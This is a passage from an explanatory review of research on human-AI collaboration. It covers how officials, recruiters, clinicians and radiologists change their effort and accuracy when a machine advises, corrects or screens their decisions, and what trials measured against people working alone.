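The same behaviour harms other people when they bear the consequences of the errors. For example, an employee who manages subscriptions for customers saves the 0.45, but the customers lose 0.2 per decision, so they would be better off if the employee had no machine.

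Easing off also does harm when the person overestimates the machine. Someone who believes it catches 80% of mistakes expects to lose only 10 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.1 by deciding faster, so they will do it even if it saves just 0.2. But the machine catches only 20%, so they lose 0.4 to save 0.2. The net loss of 0.2 cancels the whole gain from correction.

### Tennis officials change which mistakes they make

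Professional tennis allows an unusually direct test, because cameras at some tournaments recorded where the ball landed before anyone could use the recordings to overrule an official. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of letting players challenge line calls, which began in 2006. Officials still made the first call without seeing the result from Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 mm. If a player challenged the call, Hawk-Eye was used to uphold or reverse it in front of the crowd. The data cover 109 men's matches without this review and 589 with it.

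Officials mistakenly called balls "in" more often and "out" less often, whereas carelessness alone should have increased both kinds of mistake. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls up to 20 mm inside the line, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

Almog and colleagues suggest that officials were avoiding mistaken "out" calls because these cause more trouble when Hawk-Eye reverses them. Reversing a mistaken "in" call during a rally settles who won the point. A mistaken "out" call has already stopped the rally, so the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players may dispute that decision too. Calls later in the same match fit this explanation. After a public reversal, officials shifted their close calls away from the mistake they had just made,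 and the shift was larger after a mistaken "out" call.

Tournaments did not adopt review at random, which weakens the evidence. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments that they observed both with and without review, the gap between the changes on the two sides of the line shrank from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. Review also brought both publicity and feedback, so the data cannot show whether officials were responding to the publicity or to the feedback.

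Officials' overall accuracy did not clearly change under review. Their error rate on balls that landed within 100 mm of the line fell by 1.1 percentage points, which could be chance. But on serves that landed within 20 mm, which are among the hardest calls, their error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points from about 32%.

The table gives the raw rates for all balls within 100 mm of the line. The last row shows how many mistakes would have remained if officials had not changed how they made calls and players had successfully challenged the same share of mistakes.

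| Per 100 calls | Mistaken "in" | Mistaken "out" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials' mistakes without review | 5.61 | 8.28 | 13.89 |
| Officials' mistakes with review | 6.19 | 6.27 | 12.46 |
| Mistakes left after correction | 4.10 | 4.92 | 9.02 |
| Mistakes left if officials had not changed | 3.71 | 6.49 | 10.20 |

Review corrected about 28% of officials' mistakes, since players challenge only some of them. By the formula above, officials could have made about 19 mistakes per 100 calls before review stopped improving overall accuracy. They made 12.5, which was fewer than before review was introduced.

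If both mistakes are equally bad, a tournament that assumed officials would not change would undervalue the system, expecting 3.7 fewer mistakes per 100 calls when the real reduction was 4.9. But if a mistaken "in" is more than about four times as bad as a mistaken "out", it would overvalue the system, because officials call more balls "in" by mistake when they are checked. Almog and colleagues give an example in which Hawk-Eye costs $50,000 per court for a week, a mistaken "out" costs $400 and a mistaken "in" costs $4,000. The system then seems worth buying if the tournament ignores how officials change, but not if it takes that into account.

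### Baseball umpires move the boundary

In baseball, when a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire has to judge whether it passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate (a strike), or missed it (a ball). In 2026 Major League Baseball began letting players challenge these calls, with a camera system giving the final ruling. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, analysed about 4.1 million calls from 2015 to 2026.

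Their model separates an umpire who has become less careful from one who has changed policy. If a pitch is d inches inside an edge of the zone, or −d inches outside it, then before adjusting for other factors:

P(strike) = 1/(1 + exp(−(d + α)/σ))

α is how far outside the reference edge the umpire's own boundary lies, and σ is how gradually calls change from ball to strike around it. This is the same formula as the noisily rational model, with σ in the role of β. Carelessness would raise σ, whereas a stricter policy would lower α.

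In 2026 α fell by more than the trend of the previous eleven seasons predicted, meaning umpires called a smaller zone. σ stayed on its trend, so they were about as consistent as expected. For the standard fastball near the edge of the zone, they wrongly called strikes on 25.0% of pitches outside it, down from an average of 41.9% in earlier seasons. They wrongly called balls on about 15% of pitches inside it, as before. For changeups, a slower pitch, the rate of wrongly called balls rose from 13.3% to 18.1%, so umpires exchanged some mistakes for others on those pitches.

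The league also changed the official definition of the strike zone in 2026, and every umpire came under review at the same time. Lee and colleagues put all the seasons on a common scale, but they can't fully separate the effect of review from that of the new definition.

After the system overturned an incorrect ball call, umpires became more willing to call strikes on that side of the zone for the rest of the game. The change was no longer detectable by the start of their next game, although a small one could have persisted. This kind of review may change how umpires call a game without teaching them much that lasts.

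The share of mistakes that the system corrects, η, also depends on which calls the players challenge. They made 8,447 challenges, and 53.6% succeeded. But when the umpire was wrong by one to three inches and a team could challenge, the batting side did so only about 19–30% of the time and the fielding side about 31–65%. A designer who estimates η from the accuracy of the cameras alone will greatly overestimate it.

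### When a better machine draws less effort

The tennis and baseball officials decide before they know the machine's answer. Someone who sees the answer first can save effort by copying it. Dell’Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that, because of this, people can get worse results with a better machine.

In the paper's model, a person can follow the machine or investigate the case. Investigating takes effort but always reveals the right answer. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 and the effort of investigating subtracts 0.2. If the machine has a 25% chance of being wrong, the person investigates and is always right. If that chance is 15%, the person follows the machine and is right 85% of the time, so the better machine makes the person's decisions less accurate.

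The person is still better off with it, because their payoff minus effort rises from 0.80 to 0.85. The loss falls on an employer who wants accurate decisions but doesn't put in the effort to make them. In this model, someone deciding on their own behalf has no reason to prefer the worse machine.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. The recruiters had to pick out applicants with mathematical ability above a threshold. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so the right answers were known. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned them to work without AI or with an AI that they knew to be right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time. The first 12 applications were for practice, and the table shows adjusted results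 for the other 32.

| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' decisions that were right | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the better AI spent much less time than those with the worse one, but about as much as those with no AI. The worse AI seems to have made people work harder, and there is little sign that the better one made them less careful than they would have been alone. The number of clicks, the other measure of effort, did not differ significantly between the groups.

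The evidence that the worse AI led to better decisions is weak. The 1-point difference in right decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). A measure that also counted how confident recruiters were in each decision showed a clearer but only borderline significant difference. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that it would replicate. He also points out that the instructions for the two groups differed in wording as well as in the stated accuracy. Recruiters were told that one AI made "a few mistakes" and the other "some mistakes", for example, so it is unclear what they reacted to.

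Collins interprets the same data differently, concluding that following the AI too little was a bigger problem for these recruiters than following it too much. The better AI would have been right 85% of the time by itself, so the recruiters made its decisions worse by overruling it. Those with the nearly perfect AI were also right only about 85% of the time, when copying it would have made them right almost always.

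### Leaving the decision with a less accurate person

An employer can also influence effort by choosing who has the final say. Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans model this choice in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). According to Stanford HAI's account of their work, *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* (2020), the model implies that an organisation should sometimes leave a person in charge even if the AI would decide better, because people with authority have more reason to gather information.

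For example, suppose a machine has an answer in 80% of cases and is right in 95% of those. An employee decides the rest, but can study a case only before finding out whether the machine has an answer. The employee is right 90% of the time after studying a case and 60% otherwise. To the employee, a right decision is worth 5 points, and studying a case takes away 1.

If the machine's answer is final, studying affects the result in only 20% of cases, so the employee gains an average of 0.2 × 0.3 × 5 = 0.3 from studying. The employee therefore doesn't study, and 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88% of decisions are right. If the employee decides every case without seeing the machine's answers, studying gains them 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so they study every case and 90% of decisions are right. The employer does better with the employee in charge, even though the machine is more accurate in the cases it answers.

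Improving the machine can also lead to fewer correct decisions. Suppose its answers were final. If it had an answer in 30% of cases, the employee would still study every case, and 91.5% of decisions would be right. If it had an answer in 50%, the employee would stop studying, and only 77.5% would be right.

An employee who has authority but can see the machine's answers may copy them instead of studying the problem. The model by Athey and her co-authors addresses this with what they call antagonistic AI, whose answers conflict with the employee's preferences. Stanford HAI gives the example of managers who prefer to hire people like themselves. If an unbiased AI recommends other candidates, the managers may read every application to make a case for their favourites, but they then use the extra effort to defend the bias that the employer wanted to remove.

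These solutions are for an employer whose interests differ from the employee's. A person who both makes the effort and lives with the result, as with the subscription, already has the right incentive. They may still misjudge how good the machine is, but telling them accurately what it can do addresses that better than giving them a worse machine.

### Designing around what people actually do

A designer can work from measurements of how accurate people are with the machine's help, without knowing why they respond as they do. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) builds a method on this idea. An AI gives a calibrated probability x that a statement is true, and V(x) is the share of cases people get right when they see that probability. V(x) includes the effects of laziness, bias and whatever people know that the AI does not.

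The earlier rule for selective asking then applies, with c = 0 and V(x) in place of h(x). The AI should decide alone whenever its accuracy, the larger of x and 1 − x, exceeds V(x).

To estimate V, Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 people each judge whether 30 statements were true, with probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each right answer. They made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated 100% likely to be true than on those it rated 50%. They helped most when the AI was unsure, and were right 62% of the time on statements it rated 50%. When the AI gave a statement an 81% chance of being true, people were right about 79% of the time and would have done slightly better by following the AI. The AI should therefore decide when its probability is below 33% or above 69%, and people should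 decide the rest.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's probabilities | 67.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probabilities | 73.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its probabilities | 74.8% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its probabilities | 75.1% |

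A second experiment tested all of these except the one in which the AI decides everything, and the results were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. Almost all the benefit of combining people and AI came from dividing the cases between them. Showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain cases added almost nothing.

Reduced effort mattered little. People did worse than the AI on its confident cases mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Giving people less precise information from the AI would have lowered their accuracy, contrary to what the argument about falling asleep at the wheel might suggest. This is good evidence against deliberately weakening an assistant for tasks like this one, although people may respond differently when they work with the same machine for months.

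The method assumes that people's responses depend only on the probability they see, not on which cases the designer sends them. Its main objective also leaves out the time people spend, and including it would favour letting the AI decide more cases. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, the most accurate arrangement still sends people a substantial share of cases but is barely more accurate than the AI alone. On this task, giving even a little weight to the attention required of people would then justify leaving them out.

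### Good advice that people only sometimes follow

An assistant that gives advice can't control whether the person takes it. Dieckow and Murena (2026) show in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that the best possible advice can then leave someone worse off than no advice.

In their example, a user first chooses between a safe path worth 0.5 and a risky path that leads to a second choice, where the right option is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. Alone, the user takes the safe path, because they would pick at random at the second choice and get 0 on average. The assistant can identify the right option, so it recommends the risky path and then that option. The user accepts each recommendation with probability α and otherwise does what they would have done alone.

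With probability 1 − α, the user rejects the first recommendation and gets 0.5. With probability α, they take the riskier path. They then accept the second recommendation with probability α and get 1, or reject it and get 0 on average. The expected payoff is:

(1 − α)/2 + α²

This is below 0.5 whenever α is between 0 and 1/2. It is lowest at α = 1/4, at about 0.44, and is 0.74 at α = 0.8. Someone who rarely follows the advice does worse than they would alone because they may follow it into a risky position and then ignore the advice they need to get out.

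The assistant should recommend the riskier path only if α is above 1/2. Dieckow and Murena state a more general result, that an assistant which plans around the user's actual behaviour never leaves them worse off than they would be alone. But the assistant has to know that behaviour, and in simulations it did the most damage when it greatly overestimated how often the user would accept its suggestions. In another simulation, users became less willing to accept suggestions over time, and the assistant could stay silent. It learned to make suggestions only when they mattered most.

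### Too many warnings

The software that hospital doctors use to order drugs warns them about allergies, interactions and unusual doses. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues reviewed the research in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Many of the overrides were reasonable because the alert did not matter for that patient. The danger is alert fatigue, in which frequent warnings lead people to pay less attention to all of them, including the important ones.

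Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (2017). For each additional reminder during a patient's visit, the clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. They were also less likely to accept reminders when a larger share were repeats. The researchers found no evidence that a heavy workload alone reduced acceptance, or that clinicians grew less responsive to a new alert over time.

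If each additional reminder in a visit caused the 30% decline in acceptance, and the decline applied equally to every reminder, three reminders would lead to 3 × 0.7² = 1.47 times as many acceptances as one, but four would lead to only 4 × 0.7³ = 1.37 times as many. The fourth reminder would reduce the total even if it was correct and took no time to read. An assistant should therefore consider how much attention each warning takes away from the others when judging whether it is worth sending. A machine that silently corrects mistakes avoids this problem, but the person then has less chance to notice when the machine is wrong.

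### Losing the skill to decide alone

People who rely on a machine for long enough may also become worse at deciding without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for this in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), a study of four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI to mark possible growths during colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel. Doctors continued to do some examinations without it. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI.

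This suggests, but does not prove, that experienced doctors can lose some skill within months. The study did not assign patients at random, so those examined without AI in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried.

If people do lose skill, a common way of testing assistants will give misleading results. Suppose that after a year with the machine, the person in the subscription example errs 15% of the time, whether or not the machine is on. The machine corrects a fifth of these mistakes, so 12% of decisions still end up wrong. A test that switched the machine off for a day would show that having it on gains the person 0.3 per decision. But the person originally erred only 10% of the time, so they are now 0.2 per decision worse off than before they had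 the machine, not counting any effort it saves them. Measuring that loss requires a record of how well people decided before they had the machine, or a comparison group that never used it.

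## What has been measured against people working alone

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments comparing people who have a machine's help with people working alone. Most are short, and in most the machine suggests an answer and the person decides. The results can seem contradictory because researchers use different baselines. A person with a machine's help may do better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone. Neither comparison measures how much attention the person used.

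### Better than the person, worse than the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments dated January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, a machine alone and the two together. Because the experiments scored performance in different ways, the analysis expresses every difference in standard deviations. On average, people with a machine did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, which would put the typical assisted person ahead of about 74% of unassisted people. But the combinations did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

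Both results can be true because the second baseline is higher. In one experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the machine alone 73%, and people who saw the machine's answers 69%, which was 14 points better than people alone but 4 points worse than the machine alone. The same researchers used the same set-up for identifying birds in photographs. The machine was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%.

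Across the experiments, when the machine alone did better than people alone, people and the machine together beat people alone by 0.74 but fell short of the machine by 0.54. When people alone did better than the machine, the two together beat people alone by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine, though their data can't confirm this.

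The hotel reviews support the formal claim that an assistant can do better than the human alone. The comparison with the machine alone matters once we subtract c, the effort of deciding. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and looking at the machine's answer takes no extra attention. For the hotel reviews, the person gets 0.55 − c alone and 0.69 − c with the machine, while the machine alone gets 0.73, so it is best to leave the person out whatever c is. For the birds, the person and machine together get 0.90 − c, so the person should take part as long as c is below 0.17.

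Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract their results. By October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 on average. Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. Almost none of the studies were in the earlier analysis, so the pattern does not depend on older technology.

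One encouraging result from 2024 now looks less certain. The newer analysis found that AI helped people by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where the people were. Its average gain of 0.53 also calls for caution, because effects varied greatly between studies, small studies may have inflated them, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. They also counted completion time as a measure of performance, along with accuracy and quality, so the average mixes better results with saved time and can't be converted into a net benefit.

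In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision. The analysis therefore provides strong evidence about advice, but little about machines that correct a decision or act without asking.

### What people do with advice

Three other studies show how much the results of advice can vary. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, drafted AI teammates from a pool of 16 systems. In one part of the game, a team agreed on its own answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with confidence levels and explanations, and then settled on a final answer.

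In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues recruited members of the public to answer questions that ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deception. For some of the questions on which the AI model GPT-5-mini was least confident, people saw its two most likely answers before giving their own. The third study is a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Sánchez (2026) describes the trial in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning.

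The table gives the percentage of right answers or, for the doctors, the average diagnostic reasoning score. It includes the two tasks from the 2024 analysis.

| Task | People alone | Machine alone | People with the machine's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Birds in photographs | 81 | 73 | 90 |
| Quiz questions | 42.8 | 59.4 (one AI teammate at random) | 81.7 |
| Questions on which the AI was unsure | 28.4 | 37.7 | 38.3 |
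| Doctors' written cases | 74 | 92 | 76 |

The quiz teams did far better than they or a typical AI teammate did alone. They also beat the 77.6% they would have scored by always picking the better of their two AI teammates' answers. But the gain of 39 points probably overstates what the advice added. A team's first answer didn't count toward its score, and players knew that help was coming, so they may have tried less hard than they would have alone. The teams also got a second discussion, which might have helped without any AI. And the question writers deliberately chose questions on which people and machines have different weaknesses.

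The players generally judged the advice well. By the researchers' count, they missed 3.9% of the opportunities to adopt a correct suggestion and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one 1.7% of the time. But when one AI teammate agreed with their wrong answer, they failed to adopt the other teammate's correct answer 64.5% of the time. The agreement seems to have reassured them even though both had made the same mistake, which is the danger of correlated errors that Byun and Wilder analyse. Teams that relied on stated confidence were right only 52.3% of the time. With experience, teams got better at choosing between AI teammates that disagreed, picking the correct one 27% of the time at the start of a tournament and 75% by the end.

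The members of the public in the study by Xu and colleagues rarely caught the machine's errors. Seeing its suggestions raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on questions it had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on questions it had answered wrongly, though the smaller rise could be chance. Since the machine was right on 37.7% of the questions, about two thirds of the total gain came from people adopting its right answers. People who saw its suggestions answered 38.3% of the questions correctly, which is ahead of the machine alone by less than one question in the 122 tested. If the time and effort of deciding on an answer outweighed 0.6% of the value of a right answer, it would be better to use the machine's answer alone.

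The doctors gained even less from GPT-4's advice. Those who had it scored 2 points higher than those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.60), although GPT-4 alone scored 18 points higher than the unassisted doctors. A machine's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how much its advice will help.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, offer an explanation from an experiment with professional radiologists. The radiologists did no better on average when they saw an AI's predictions, but they did better when they had information about the patient that the AI lacked. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they could see themselves, which is the double counting that Amin and colleagues model. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can overcome these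 errors, each case should go to either a radiologist or the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Advice that doesn't change accuracy also leaves people worse off if it takes any time to read.

Advice has worked better where people could check it at a glance. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 colonoscopies in which software marked possible growths on the screen during the examination. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. A doctor can judge a marked spot by looking at it, but may have to reason through the whole case again to check a suggested diagnosis. That could explain why the colonoscopy software helped and GPT-4 did not, though the two trials differ in many other ways.

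### Combining answers without showing them

A designer can avoid some of these problems by collecting the person's answer and the machine's answer separately and using a rule to choose between them. Xu and colleagues did this with 952 questions in their main test. The majority answer among the people they asked was right 49.9% of the time, and GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time. They tried several rules that used the machine's answer unless its confidence was low, and the best rule was right 69.3% of the time.

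The rule beat people alone by 19 points, but did so by using the machine's answer for at least 93% of the questions. Its gain over the machine alone was 0.4 points, or about four questions. A study of this size had only a 5.4% chance of detecting such a small effect, and picking the best of several rules tends to overstate the gain. It is safest to treat the gain as zero. Even if it is real, the cost of paying several people for their time would probably outweigh it.

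The gain was small for two reasons. People were right and the machine wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing could not have raised accuracy above about 78%. The machine was also about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and on the questions about deception its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. As the algebra of selective asking showed, a machine can divide the work well only if it can identify the cases in which the person does better.

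Combining separate answers has worked better with medical professionals. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses for more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than professionals alone or AI alone, because people and models tended to make different errors. Xu and colleagues recruited members of the public, who had less knowledge to add, and this may explain much of the difference.

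The diagnosis study is closer to the formal model of correction than the advice studies are. People diagnose each case exactly as they would alone, and the combined answer may then overrule them, so any gain in accuracy is a gain at every c. Such a rule might not work as well in practice. The no-free-lunch theorem of Peng and colleagues means that success on these cases does not guarantee success on others. Doctors might also take less care over their diagnoses if they knew these would be combined with an AI's.

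### Fewer readings and more cancers found

The strongest evidence that a machine can both improve decisions and save attention comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to one that used AI.

In the AI group, software gave nearly every examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations with a score of 8 or more. Radiologists had instructions to display these marks only after reading the images themselves. The software therefore allocated and guided the radiologists' attention, but it did not make or reverse any decision.

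An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which Sánchez summarises, found that the AI procedure needed 44.3% fewer readings. The procedure also detected more cancers, 6.1 per 1,000 women compared with 5.1, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer...* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) then reported on all the women.

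| | With AI | Standard procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |

Radiologists found 5.5 cancers per 1,000 readings with AI and 2.4 without it. The trial counted readings but didn't time them, so it doesn't show exactly how much time the radiologists saved. A reading with AI would have to take about 80% longer than one without it to cancel the saving. If the increase is smaller than that, the AI procedure finds more cancers with less attention, so it does better however much weight is given to the attention each decision takes.

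Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) checked for later harm in the final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity...*, by counting cancers diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the AI procedure is unlikely to have raised the rate by more than 18%. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

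These results compare the AI procedure with two radiologists, which is a harder standard to beat than one person alone. The trial did not test the AI by itself. It also did not measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm, as Sánchez points out. A full calculation would also have to put a value on the radiologists' attention and on how the results affect the women.

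AI helped these radiologists but not those in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, possibly because a high risk score brought in a second reader. This could improve the result even if the first reader gave the score too little weight. The radiologists also rejected much of what the machine flagged. Hernström and colleagues told them to call women back for tests if the risk score was in the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they called back only 38.9% of these women. Without this filtering, false alarms would probably have risen. The trial tested the scores and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

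Across the studies in *AutoAnalysis*, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, relative both to people alone and to whichever of the two did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

### Interrupting only when something looks wrong

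An AI assistant can also save people's attention by interrupting them only for likely mistakes. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya, built software called AI Consult to do this. OpenAI, its partner in the first study, explains that the software gives clinicians recommendations at key points during a patient's visit. It checks what the clinician has entered in the patient's record and interrupts only if it finds a likely error. The clinician decides what to do, and the software cannot correct anything itself.

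The first study covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Devex reports that the software reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. In a randomised trial that followed, 52 clinicians used a newer version of the software and 51 used the same record system without it, according to ReachMD. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the trial involved more than 9,600 patients. Clinicians with the software made better decisions, but their patients did not do measurably better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the software and 2.0% without it.

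With about 4,800 patients in each group, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 0.6 points in either direction. The results are therefore consistent with the software cutting treatment failures by a fifth or increasing them somewhat. Many primary care patients also recover whatever the clinician does, so a mistake often doesn't change the outcome.

Fourteen days may also be too short to show the benefit of the most valuable corrections. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician in Nairobi who heard a sign of a heart defect in an infant and credits the software with making sure it was not missed. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. If the child had gone home untreated, the harm might have taken months to appear. Cases like this are too rare for a trial of this size to measure, but they could account for much of the software's value.

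Both Kenyan studies compare clinicians who had the software with clinicians who did not, which is the right baseline for the formal claim, but none of these results include how much of the clinicians' time the software took. Software that flags only likely errors should take less time than software that gives feedback on every case, but how much less depends on how often it raises false alarms.

### Switching off a teammate

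The quiz tournaments also tested something close to an off switch. In another part of the game, AI teammates could answer without asking anyone. A wrong answer shut the team out of the question and could lose it points. Players could mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering for the rest of the game.

Gor and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the players had muted their AI teammates at other times or not at all. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving the AI on. Together, they gained 79% of what they could have gained with perfect foresight. But 73% of their decisions to mute came too late, often after the AI had lost them points, and one strong team muted too much.

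These machines acted first, unlike a machine that waits in the off-switch game, and people had to work out from a few mistakes whether to stop them. The results suggest that people can do this fairly well when errors are visible and do little harm. The results are less reassuring for errors that do serious harm the first time, because the players usually needed to see a machine fail before they muted it.

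### The theory's own kind of assistant, tested with people

Of these studies, only *AssistanceZero* tested a machine built to solve an assistance game. Its Minecraft assistant uses the player's actions to work out which house they want, and it acts without asking. If the assistant builds a wall too high and the player removes one of the extra blocks, it removes the others.

In simulations, a model of a human builder took 245 actions alone and 179 with the assistant, or 27% fewer. The houses built with the assistant were also slightly closer to complete, at 92.6% compared with 90.0%. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper saved only about 4 actions. That method is closer to how developers usually begin training chatbots.

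The researchers then tested the assistant with real players. Each participant built the same house five times. After a practice build, they built it alone, with the new assistant, with the imitating assistant and with an expert human helper, in random order. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert.

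The count of actions covers every block the player placed or removed, including those placed or removed to undo the assistant's mistakes. That makes it a better measure of the player's effort than most of the studies above provide. But it leaves out the effort of watching the assistant and deciding whether to step in, so a player could take fewer actions and still have to concentrate harder.

The experiment supports the theory's claim that a machine can save a person effort by learning their goal. It doesn't test Milli and colleagues' claim that a machine can learn what someone wants well enough to overrule their choices. Hawk-Eye and baseball's camera system do overrule people, but the right answer there depends on where the ball went, not on what anyone wants. A direct test would need people who pursue their own goals and sometimes choose badly by their own standards, and a machine that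 is free to act against their choices. It would also need a way to find out afterwards which choice the person really preferred, such as asking them once they had lived with the result.
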